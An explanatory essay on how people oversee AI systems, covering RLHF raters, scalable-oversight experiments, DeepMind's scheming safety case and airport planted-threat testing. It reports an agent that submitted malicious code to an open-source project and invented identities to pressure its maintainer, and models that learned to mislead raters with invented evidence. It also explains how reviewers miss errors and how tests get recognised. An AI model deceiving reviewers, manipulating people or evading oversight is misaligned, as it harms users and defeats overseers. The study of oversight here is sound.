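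In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It also invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, refused, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

Sinan Can Demir, a volunteer and a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had warned the maintainer that the code was malicious, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent argued with him in the public discussion, and a second account, also run by the agent, claimed to have reviewed the code and found it useful. Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI, and he began to doubt himself. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, evaluated it with Claude's help, and confirmed that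 it was malicious.

Demir's doubts show the risk of relying on a second opinion. A nurse in an operating room can see who is agreeing with the surgeon, but a developer on a public website may not be able to see that one agent supplied both the contribution and an apparently independent reviewer. Demir settled the matter by testing the code, whose behavior didn't depend on what anyone argued.

The conditions were also much better than those of Anthropic's testers. Demir was investigating one suspicious contribution rather than the fiftieth prompt of a session, with no time limit or quota, and the maintainer was protecting his own project. A developer with dozens of pull requests waiting might not have run the code.

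One success isn't enough to estimate how often reviewers catch malicious contributions, and the ones they merge are less likely to become public. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Its monitoring was also slower than it should have been. The activity began on 25 July, but the security team noticed it only on 28 July, when a general alert picked up unusual data transfers. The team then stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

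## Raters and researchers who check AI models for their developers

Coding agents behave as they do partly because people rated AI models' answers during training. Some of these raters are contractors paid by the hour to compare answers. Developers also need people to check work that is beyond the checkers' own knowledge and to judge whether a model is safe enough to use. A programmer who approves a bad command usually harms one project, but a mistake that raters make regularly can affect everyone who uses the model.

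### How ratings train a model

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any answer a score that predicts what raters would prefer. The developer then trains the main model to write answers that score highly.

Reward models usually link scores to preferences with this formula:

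**P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))**

Suppose hurried raters choose a polished wrong answer over a plain correct one 70% of the time. The reward model will learn to score the polished answer about 0.85 higher, because a gap of that size corresponds to a 70% preference.

Training can then exaggerate the preference. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. In the standard version, fully successful training multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by

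**e^(score gap / weight of the penalty)**

With an illustrative weight of 0.2, the odds of the polished wrong answer rise about 69-fold. A model that used to write the two answers equally often would now write the wrong one almost 99% of the time, even though three in ten raters rejected it. Real training doesn't follow this calculation exactly, but it still steers the model toward the raters' habit, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

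Human ratings matter most for tasks that a program can't mark, such as medical explanations or advice. A program can mark a maths answer or test a piece of code, so training on those tasks needs no human opinion.

### Minutes per answer

OSnews quotes a 2023 Bloomberg report on contractors who rated answers from Google's chatbot. Some had as little as three minutes to audit an answer. The raters had no specific expertise in the subjects, which ranged from medication doses to state laws.

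*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Their jobs included rating search results and testing chatbots. Many had an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those who did felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all the workers surveyed, 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

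The union and its partner recruited people through social media and worker networks, so workers with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The survey also measured opinions about the time limits, not mistakes in the ratings. But a rater who doesn't know the right dose of a medicine needs to look it up, and three minutes leaves little time to do so.

Raters of Gemini, Google's chatbot, could once skip questions outside their expertise. In late 2024, Android Authority covered a TechCrunch report that they had lost much of that freedom. Google defended seeking their ratings by saying it wants feedback on a wide range of factors.

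Raters can judge some factors without expertise, such as whether an answer about medication is well organised. But if a form asks only which answer is better overall, a rater who chooses one for its layout also rewards any wrong dose it contains. Separate questions about layout and accuracy would help if raters could answer "I don't know" to the question about accuracy. Some workers told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they were frustrated because they couldn't give detailed feedback that might improve the tool.

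### Scores and dismissals

GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, employed about 1,400 raters under a contract with Google in spring 2025, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025). General raters started at $16 an hour. "Super raters", who usually had a master's or a doctorate, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work.

Content moderators at GlobalLogic had to maintain an accuracy rate of 97%, which allows six mistakes in 200 decisions. Fraizer doesn't explain how the company decides what counts as a mistake. It could compare the moderators' decisions with an answer key, a supervisor's decisions or each other's. The company also forbade them to ask each other too many questions, which limited one way of getting a difficult case right.

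Fraizer describes workers who lost their jobs during a dispute over union organising. HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025) reports that more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products also lost their jobs in August 2025, without warning, according to the workers. Workers allege that this was part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer, and Google replied that the raters "are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet" (Alphabet is Google's parent company) and that Hitachi is responsible for their working conditions. These reports don't show that GlobalLogic fired people for low scores, but people who have seen colleagues dismissed without warning have a strong reason to protect their scores.

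Online platforms link scores to work more explicitly. On Prolific, for example, each worker has an approval rate, and clients can restrict their tasks to people above a certain level. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) set the minimum at 97% for one experiment in *Confirmation bias*, so workers with lower rates never saw the task. Clients have good reason to exclude people who click at random, but the rule also makes it risky for workers to submit an answer that a client might think is wrong.

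Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors who were helping to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. A rater who does this gives the developer a model's preferences instead of the human judgement it paid for, but can still meet almost any throughput target. If several raters consult the same model, they may even agree more often.

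### Punishing the rater who is right

An agreement score can penalise careful work even when nobody cheats. Suppose five raters each compare the same 100 pairs of answers. In ten of the pairs, the more polished answer contains a subtle error, such as a misplaced decimal point in a dose. Four raters miss all ten errors, and the fifth catches them all. On the other 90 pairs, the majority is right and each rater agrees with it 95% of the time.

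| | Each of the four | The fifth rater |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 95.5% | 85.5% |
| Correct choices | 85.5% | 95.5% |

A company that dropped everyone below 90% agreement would drop only the fifth rater. If it hired a replacement who worked like the other four, average agreement would rise from 93.5% to 95.5%, and the reward model would receive no correct choices on the ten pairs with subtle errors.

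The four may be diligent but have too little time, or not know enough to recognise the mistake, like the 69% of people who missed the rule-based error in Beck and colleagues' experiment. An answer key would help the fifth rater only if whoever wrote it had also noticed the errors, so a key based on the majority's choices wouldn't help.

Agreement does identify some bad raters. Someone who chose at random would side with the majority only half the time, far below 90%. But a low score can belong to either the worst rater or the best. A company could tell them apart by asking dissenters for their reasons and having an expert review a sample of the disputed pairs. This costs more than calculating a percentage, but the expert would need to see only disputed pairs, not all 100.

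### Models that learn to persuade

If hurried raters tend to reward answers that merely look right, training could produce a model whose mistakes are harder to see. Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long reading passage or solved a programming problem. The researchers knew the correct results, and compared people's judgements of a model before and after RLHF.

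After the training, the model was better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems. Nobody had instructed the model to mislead, but it had learned to support wrong reading answers with selective or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

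The models are old and the time limits were short, so we can't tell from these figures how much today's training lowers the catch rate. They do show that a model can earn better ratings without getting better at the task. If the same people supply the ratings and judge the result, the developer will see higher approval and may mistake it for progress.

Other research suggests that more persuasive models can also mislead people without further training. Recchia and colleagues cite a study by Khan and colleagues (2024), who had models act as consultants and argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges agreed more often with the stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate.

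### Checking work beyond the reviewer's knowledge

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge work they can't fully check themselves. In debate, for example, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers hope that a true claim will be easier to defend than a false one, so that the judge can get the answer right without knowing the subject.

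Recchia and colleagues tested two simple methods. They told people that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", which is roughly what a real reviewer knows.

In their first study, 192 people from Prolific each answered four questions with two possible answers. The topics were medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and then gave a final answer. The researchers had chosen the questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, answered three of each person's four correctly. Half of the participants also read the AI's arguments for both answers before questioning it.

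People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the AI and questioning it. They would have scored 75% if they had copied its direct answers.

Recchia and colleagues' figures also show roughly how well participants told right answers from wrong ones. Each of the 192 participants had one question on which the AI's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of them got it right, a catch rate of 37.5%. Since overall accuracy was 71%, participants must have disagreed with about 18% of the AI's correct answers. That makes d′ about 0.6, compared with about 2.5 for the imaginary checker who reviewed 1,000 outputs.

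Even the 37.5% figure overstates how well the participants did. In 20 of the 72 cases, the AI switched to arguing for the correct answer during the conversation. Another 12 involved slips, outside help, prior knowledge or no useful information. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the 192, people caught the AI contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions wouldn't work against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

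Reading arguments for both answers didn't significantly improve accuracy overall, but it did help on the questions where the AI was wrong, with no matching loss where it was right. This is the most encouraging result in the study, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. It offers some support for Turner's untested advice that an AI agent should explain why a competent analyst might disagree with it.

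### Twenty minutes of research per question

The participants may have had too little time and nothing to check the AI against. Recchia and colleagues' second study gave people more time and access to the web. Its 106 participants, all British freelancers, each answered 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

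The freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. At 20 minutes a question, the whole group spent around 1,700 hours on research and was right about as often as if they had copied the AI.

Doing research also made people in both groups more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. One possible reason is that a wrong answer can consist mostly of true statements. Someone who looks up five statements and finds them all correct has more reason to trust the answer, but may not have checked a sixth that is false. The lists of suggested points should have helped, because experts thought that for each wrong answer, at least one point would lead a researcher in the right direction, though often most of the others would not.

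Both studies used AI models from 2023 and people with little knowledge of the subjects, so they can't show how well an experienced lawyer would do with a current model. Recchia and colleagues chose questions that are difficult for non-specialists because scalable oversight is meant for that situation.

Bowman and colleagues (2022) had earlier reported a more encouraging result, that people who could question a model did better than the model alone or people working without it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants simply answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest.

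Answering the questions you know and copying the model on the rest works well as long as you know things the model doesn't. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 questions out of 100 and the model is right on 75% of any group of questions. The person gets 20 right alone and 60 of the other 80 by copying, for a total of 80, compared with 75 for the model alone. If the model later learns everything the person knows, the strategy no longer adds anything. A developer who saw the score of 80 might conclude that people could supervise the model, when they had only been filling gaps in its knowledge.

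### Judging research without an answer key

Recchia and colleagues could calculate accuracy because their questions had known answers, but much of the work developers would like AI to do doesn't. The value of a safety research proposal, for instance, may depend on how future models will behave, so it can be uncertain for years. Until it becomes clear, about the only way to measure someone's judgement of the proposal is to see whether other people agree with it.

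In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton had ten safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers read each proposal, marked it from 1 to 5 and recorded how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their marks. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

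| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so experienced researchers did little better than chance at first. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. It seems to have helped only when a researcher felt strongly confident afterwards, which happened in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons.

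Baig and colleagues built a test for AI models from the clearest cases. They kept a pair of proposals if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had marked them at least two points apart. They also limited how often each proposal could appear. These rules left 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with the chosen preferences 77% of the time, which Baig and colleagues use as their estimate of expert accuracy. The best AI model scored 60%.

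The 77% is an estimate of how often experts agree with one another about unusually clear cases. To see how it relates to being right, suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that every expert picks it with probability p, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Two experts then agree with probability

**p² + (1 − p)²**

Two experts would agree 77% of the time if each were right about 87% of the time. They would also agree 77% of the time if each were right only about 13% of the time, because people who share a mistaken view agree as often as people who share a correct one. Such low accuracy is far-fetched for a whole field, but experts could plausibly share a blind spot about one kind of proposal, and their agreement rate alone wouldn't reveal it.

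The estimate is also uncertain because it rests on 85 pairs, many of which share a proposal. Often no single outsider had read both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues compared one outsider's mark for the first with another's for the second. They think this makes the 77% slightly too low.

Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement in recordings of the experts' discussions. In 17% of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Talking can fix mistakes like these, which is a reason to let raters ask each other questions. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about how AI systems behave, and another 21% from different views on what makes research worth doing. A manager who scored these researchers on agreement would press them to adopt the majority's opinion on unsettled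 questions.

### Safety arguments that count on human review

Developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims its developers never intended.

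DeepMind argued that a scheming model under human oversight would need two things to cause severe harm: basic awareness of its own situation and the ability to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans. According to its tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have both. DeepMind based the first claim on a comparison with employees, reasoning that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

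Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months examining DeepMind's scheming inability safety case (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). They found that DeepMind had supported a comparison in it with a short argument from intuition, without case studies or other data. The safety case also didn't specify who would review the model's work or how.

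Barrett and colleagues doubt that the way people oversee employees would work for AI. A model can act faster than a person and produce more than people can realistically read. Copies of the same model may also make the same mistake at once. Reviewers are subject to automation bias, time pressure and too many alerts, and the model's output may manipulate them.

They also looked for cases in which ordinary oversight had failed, including two accidents that involved no stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In July 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone.

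These examples have two weaknesses. Barrett and colleagues define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and by that definition CrowdStrike is a counterexample but Knight Capital is not, because its loss was too small. Both were also accidents, while DeepMind's comparison concerned sabotage. But if a harmful change can get past ordinary checks by accident, someone who wanted to cause harm might get a similar one through without much skill.

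Reviewers are more likely to stop a plan that needs many harmful steps. If a reviewer has an independent 10% chance of noticing each bad step, and stops the plan on noticing any of them, they will stop a plan with 20 bad steps about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰), but a plan with one only 10% of the time. DeepMind's confidence in oversight is therefore more plausible for a long campaign than for a single faulty update. That confidence also depends on reviewers being hard to fool, but most testers in Anthropic's coding study approved a dangerous command that nobody had tried to disguise.

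DeepMind's position is more cautious than a claim that people will catch the model, because its argument also relies on the model's poor test results. Barrett and colleagues accept these results as moderate evidence that the model performed badly on those tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had itself identified several of the weaknesses in relying on human oversight. According to the review, DeepMind considered its list of possible objections important but expected the safety case to hold in the near future.

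It is also unclear whether DeepMind used the safety case to decide on deployment or published it only as research. Barrett and colleagues judged it by the stricter standard that suits a deployment decision. They praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and its tests, because outsiders couldn't otherwise have examined them.

A safety case that relies on human review could state how many outputs each reviewer handles and what share of the harmful ones they catch. A developer could measure that share by planting harmless imitations of sabotage in its staff's ordinary work.

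## Airport baggage screening: testing reviewers with planted errors

Airports have planted imitation threats in baggage screeners' ordinary work for more than twenty years. Screeners search X-ray images of luggage for guns, knives and bombs. Hardly any bags contain one, so a screener could stop paying attention for a long time before anyone noticed. Like many people who review AI outputs, screeners have to find rare problems among many items that are fine.

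### How threat image projection works

Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray picture of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag, so that the bag seems to contain the weapon. US aviation officials hoped the software would make screeners more diligent, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000).

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray images of between 1% and 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the software put it there. If it did, the screener checks the image again with the added picture removed. If it didn't, staff inspect the bag itself. The software records whether the screener detected each planted weapon.

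A screener's score is the share of planted weapons they catch, so working faster or agreeing with colleagues more often doesn't raise it. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

### Why people miss rare threats

The software is also meant to help screeners notice real weapons, because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed it in 2005 with simulated baggage. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people missed four times as large a share of the targets, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016).

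In visual search experiments, people have to respond to every image and can often look for as long as they like, yet they still miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Requiring a reviewer to click on every output therefore doesn't solve the problem of missed errors when errors are rare.

The effect can vary between targets in the same task. Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

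Professionals miss rare targets too. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even then, only about 1% of the scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work.

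The laboratory readers knew they were in an experiment, so rarity wasn't the only difference. But Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been at least as motivated when they thought a real patient was waiting for the result.

### Overlooking errors and hesitating to report them

People might miss rare targets because they become worse at telling them apart from everything else, which would lower d′. Or they might require stronger evidence before saying "yes", which would leave d′ unchanged but reduce both the catch rate and the false alarm rate.

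Suppose the checker who reviewed 1,000 outputs became more reluctant to object and wrongly flagged 1% of the good ones instead of 5%. At the same d′, the catch rate would fall from 80% to about 56%. The checker would catch 17 of the 30 errors instead of 24, but would raise about 39 fewer false alarms, so the checker's accuracy would go up.

The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study also had a lower false-alarm rate in ordinary work (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Their figures give a d′ of about 1.4 in ordinary work and 1.8 in the laboratory. With only 50 cancers, the difference in d′ could be due to chance.

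A larger body of evidence suggests that people become reluctant to report targets when they are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before saying that one was present (1.8 standard deviations more, on average). Their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Professionals did not clearly differ from novices. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, possibly because some studies with weaker results were never published, so the true average could be lower.

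This reluctance is often sensible. If nearly every output is correct, a doubtful one is probably correct too, so a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should let it through. An employer who ranks reviewers by accuracy therefore encourages the reluctance, even though missing a bomb or a cancer is far worse than raising a false alarm.

For AI, this suggests that each remaining error may become harder to catch as the machine improves. That is an extrapolation, since Caruso and colleagues combined experiments on searching images, not on reading reports or code. People also became more reluctant to report a target when they learned after every image whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept reminding them how rare targets were.

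Caruso and colleagues describe experiments with the opposite result. People classified things one at a time, without feedback, and as examples of a category became rare, they widened the category to include doubtful cases. Many reviewers of AI output seldom find out whether they were right, so some might likewise flag more doubtful cases as errors become rarer.

### A better AI and a less attentive recruiter

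A better machine also gives people less reason to check it. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés to judge the applicants' mathematical ability. The researcher knew the applicants' ability from an international test of adult skills (Collins, *Human-AI collaboration*, 2024). Some recruiters, chosen at random, received recommendations from an algorithm.

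According to Big Think, recruiters with the better algorithm spent less time and effort on each résumé and judged applicants less well than recruiters with the weaker one. They tended to follow the recommendations blindly and didn't improve with practice. Recruiters with the weaker algorithm stayed more critical and got better at using it.

This doesn't mean companies should buy worse software. If the better algorithm alone was more accurate than either group of recruiters, a company might do best to let it decide and check a sample of its decisions. The recruiters were also judging ability from indirect evidence rather than looking for a definite mistake.

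In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found a milder version of the effect. They paid people online to judge whether statements were true, and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability. People tried less hard when the AI was confident, but the estimate helped them more than trying less hurt them. They would have done even better on the statements the AI was confident about if they had just followed it. When the AI was uncertain, its estimate added little to what people could work out for themselves.

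That experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. In a 2026 revision, the researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the best division of work between people and the AI would be negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

### When a better machine makes up for a laxer reviewer

When errors become rarer, reviewers can miss a larger share of them and still let fewer through. When half the scans showed cancer, Evans and colleagues' radiologists missed 12% of the cancers, or 60 per 1,000 scans. When 1% of scans showed cancer, they missed 30% of the cancers, or three per 1,000 scans.

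The same arithmetic applies to AI outputs. This table uses invented rates, starting with a machine that is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer who catches 80% of its errors:

| Machine's error rate | Reviewer's catch rate | Errors that get through per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10 |
| 3% | 70% | 9 |
| 3% | 60% | 12 |
| 1% | 50% | 5 |
| 1% | 0% | 10 |

Replacing the 5% machine with the 3% machine reduces the errors that get through only if the reviewer still catches more than two-thirds of the new machine's errors. With the 1% machine, the reviewer could stop checking altogether and no more errors would get through than at the start.

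Small improvements are therefore riskier than large ones if they make reviewers much less careful. An organisation may also use a better machine for more work. If a machine with a 1% error rate produces 5,000 outputs instead of 1,000 and the reviewer catches half the errors, 25 will get through. The remaining errors may also be more serious or harder to spot than the ones the improvement removed.

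Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a person should check if they want to minimise the total time spent on checking, repairs and the consequences of missed errors. In this model, each extra minute of checking is less likely than the last to turn up an error. The best checking time is

**T × ln(error rate / threshold)**, where **threshold = T / (cost of a missed error − cost of a repair)**

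Here T is the average time it takes to find an error that is present, and the time lost to a missed error or a repair is also in minutes. In Lijo's example, T is five minutes, a missed error loses 600 minutes and a repair takes 10. The threshold is then about 0.85%, and checking isn't worth the time if the machine is wrong less often than that.

Above the threshold in the model, a more accurate machine saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through. When the machine is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer should check each output for about 12 minutes and will catch 92% of the errors. When it is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer should check each output for less than a minute and will catch only 15%. In both cases, about 8.5 errors per 1,000 outputs get through.

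A low catch rate can therefore be a reasonable choice, as long as the reviewer knows how often the machine is wrong. Someone who thinks the 10% machine is wrong only 1% of the time will check for less than a minute and let about 85 errors through. Lijo saw a similar pattern in an experiment where AI models did the reviewing. When told the true error rate, the models let no wrong figures through. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, they checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs.

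### How many planted errors a test needs

When the machine is accurate, it makes too few real errors for an organisation to measure a reviewer's catch rate from them. Two hundred ordinary outputs with an error rate of 1% contain about two errors, and somebody would have to find those two independently to know whether the reviewer had missed them.

Planted errors avoid both difficulties. If a reviewer misses a share m of errors, the chance of catching all of n planted errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. The upper limit on the miss rate, at 95% confidence, is the value of m that makes this chance 5%:

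**m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. The table shows what a perfect score proves:

| Test | Errors in the test | Upper limit on the miss rate after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ordinary outputs, 1% of them wrong | about 2 | 78% |
| 20 planted errors | 20 | 14% |
| 60 planted errors | 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 planted errors | 300 | 1.0% |

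A reviewer who catches both errors in the ordinary batch could still miss three-quarters of errors and have been lucky. Catching all of 60 planted errors supports the claim that the reviewer misses fewer than 5%. If the reviewer misses three of the 60, that limit rises to about 12%. The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones and that the reviewer's attention stays the same.

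Anthropic planted one command per tester, which gave a precise catch rate for the whole group but very little information about any individual tester.

If errors are planted at an airport's usual rate, in 3% of outputs, a reviewer has to check 2,000 outputs to encounter 60 of them. At three minutes per output, this takes 100 hours, only three of which are spent on outputs with planted errors. Someone also has to write 60 believable errors, keep a record of them and make sure that none takes effect if the reviewer approves it.

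Ranking reviewers takes more tests than showing that one is competent. Buser and colleagues studied four years of data from a European airport, where 728 screeners were shown almost 1.2 million planted weapons. They calculated how much of the difference between screeners' scores was real, rather than due to some screeners getting easier images. With about 100 planted weapons per screener, 70% of the difference was real, as long as screeners missed more than a tenth of the weapons on average.

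That is enough for a first impression, but experts recommend at least 80% before a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 80% took an average of 214 planted weapons per screener. In the last six months of the study it took 324, because most screeners scored so highly that it was hard to tell them apart. About 82% of screeners hadn't seen that many, so an airport that sent people for retraining on those scores would have chosen some of them by chance.

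### Do the scores predict real catches?

Buser and colleagues could compare the scores with results from a more realistic test. The airport also sent people through security with actual prohibited items, such as guns, knives and bombs, without warning the screeners. The researchers used 1,184 of these covert tests, all with the item in a bag.

Screeners who scored higher on planted weapons were more likely to pass covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had odds of passing that were nearly 50% higher, which would take a screener from the average pass rate of 79% to about 85%. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues that found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another.

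The scores also overstated how well screeners detected real weapons, because screeners caught a larger share of the planted ones. An airport can use the scores to compare screeners or notice a decline, but it shouldn't expect someone who catches 90% of planted weapons to catch 90% of real ones.

### Do planted errors improve attention?

Planted errors might make reviewers more careful as well as measure how careful they are. In experiments reported in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for rare letters among similar shapes. The researchers scattered extra targets through the task and told the students after each one that a target had been there. In one version, the students' catch rate for ordinary targets rose from 68% to 76%, with no significant change in false alarms.

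The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students had to look for both T's and O's but the planted targets were always the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had met most often in the planted trials and didn't examine more shapes overall, which may explain this.

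An office that planted only wrong figures might therefore teach its reviewers to look at figures, and they might still miss conclusions that don't follow from the evidence. Letters on a screen are much simpler than either kind of error, so this needs testing on real reviewers.

Other attempts to help people find rare targets have had less success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised the catch rate, and they also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not raise sensitivity above the level achieved by having two people screen each case.

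### Recognising the test

A test works only if reviewers can't tell it from ordinary work. Screeners at one international airport thought that about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic, according to research that Buser and colleagues cite. A screener who recognises these images as tests can score well on them without being good at finding real weapons.

Screeners become familiar with even realistic planted images. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied had two collections of about 1,000 images, and each collection showed about 250 objects from four angles. Screeners saw about 690 planted images a year on average, so they typically saw each object more than once a year. The airport replaced as little as 10% of the images annually. The average score rose over the four years studied, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned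 the images. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

Test questions in data labelling have the same weakness. Companies that pay people to label data often mix in questions with known answers, and may drop workers who get too many wrong. Good test questions take effort to write, so companies have a reason to reuse them. Workers who remember the questions or tell each other about them can then answer those carefully and rush through everything else. Test questions also need clear answers, so they are unlike the ambiguous cases where companies most need good judgement.

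Evans and colleagues disguised their tests more carefully, giving each planted mammogram a fictitious name, identity number and patient history. None of the radiologists reported recognising one as a test. The researchers called the process challenging but thought hospitals could make it routine.

### Kinds of error that nobody plants

People can plant only errors they have thought of. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, suggests a way to find out how much this matters:

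**reviewer's miss rate on the machine's own errors / reviewer's miss rate on planted errors**

A ratio of 1 means the planted errors are a fair test. If a reviewer misses 10% of planted errors but 30% of the machine's own, the ratio is 3, and the test makes the reviewer look much better than they are. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a test made up only of typing errors could easily have produced a similar ratio.

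To calculate the ratio, an organisation needs a sample of the machine's real errors, which it can get only by having someone thoroughly examine some approved outputs. It can then plant those errors in later work. Evans and colleagues similarly included scans on which earlier readers had missed a cancer that was visible in hindsight. Real errors like these make better tests than invented ones because a reviewer has already missed them.

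### Working for the score

Once pay or a job depends on the catch rate, screeners have a reason to raise it by pressing the button whenever a bag looks slightly odd. The software at the airport Buser and colleagues studied didn't report each screener's false alarm rate, so a high catch rate could have come from skill or from flagging too many bags. Staff had to inspect every flagged bag in which the software hadn't planted a threat, which presumably discouraged excessive caution, but a reviewer who rejects AI outputs may be able to pass the extra work on to somebody else.

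Organisations can plant correct outputs as well as errors, to measure false alarms. They can also keep individual scores out of pay decisions, so that reviewers have less reason to try to spot the tests, and use the results instead to decide how many outputs each reviewer should handle or whether a remedy such as cognitive forcing works for their staff.

If screeners only ever meet planted weapons, they may also assume that a bag is safe once the software indicates that a suspicious object isn't a test. Buser and colleagues say this is one reason airports still need covert tests, which remind screeners that a real weapon could turn up. Covert tests also cover bag searches and pat-downs, which pictures on a screen can't test. An insurer could run a covert test by sending a fictional patient's claim through the whole process, to see whether anyone opens the file and whether a doctor who disagrees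 with the algorithm can change the decision.

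## Laws that require a human reviewer

Laws on automated decisions rely on indirect signs that a human review was real, such as the reviewer's authority, training and time, and how often reviewers overrule the machine. They do so because a judge deciding whether anyone really reviewed a refused loan usually has only the file and the company's account of its procedure. An airport, by contrast, can measure a screener's catch rate because it knows which weapons it planted as tests.

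### Article 22 and the token reviewer

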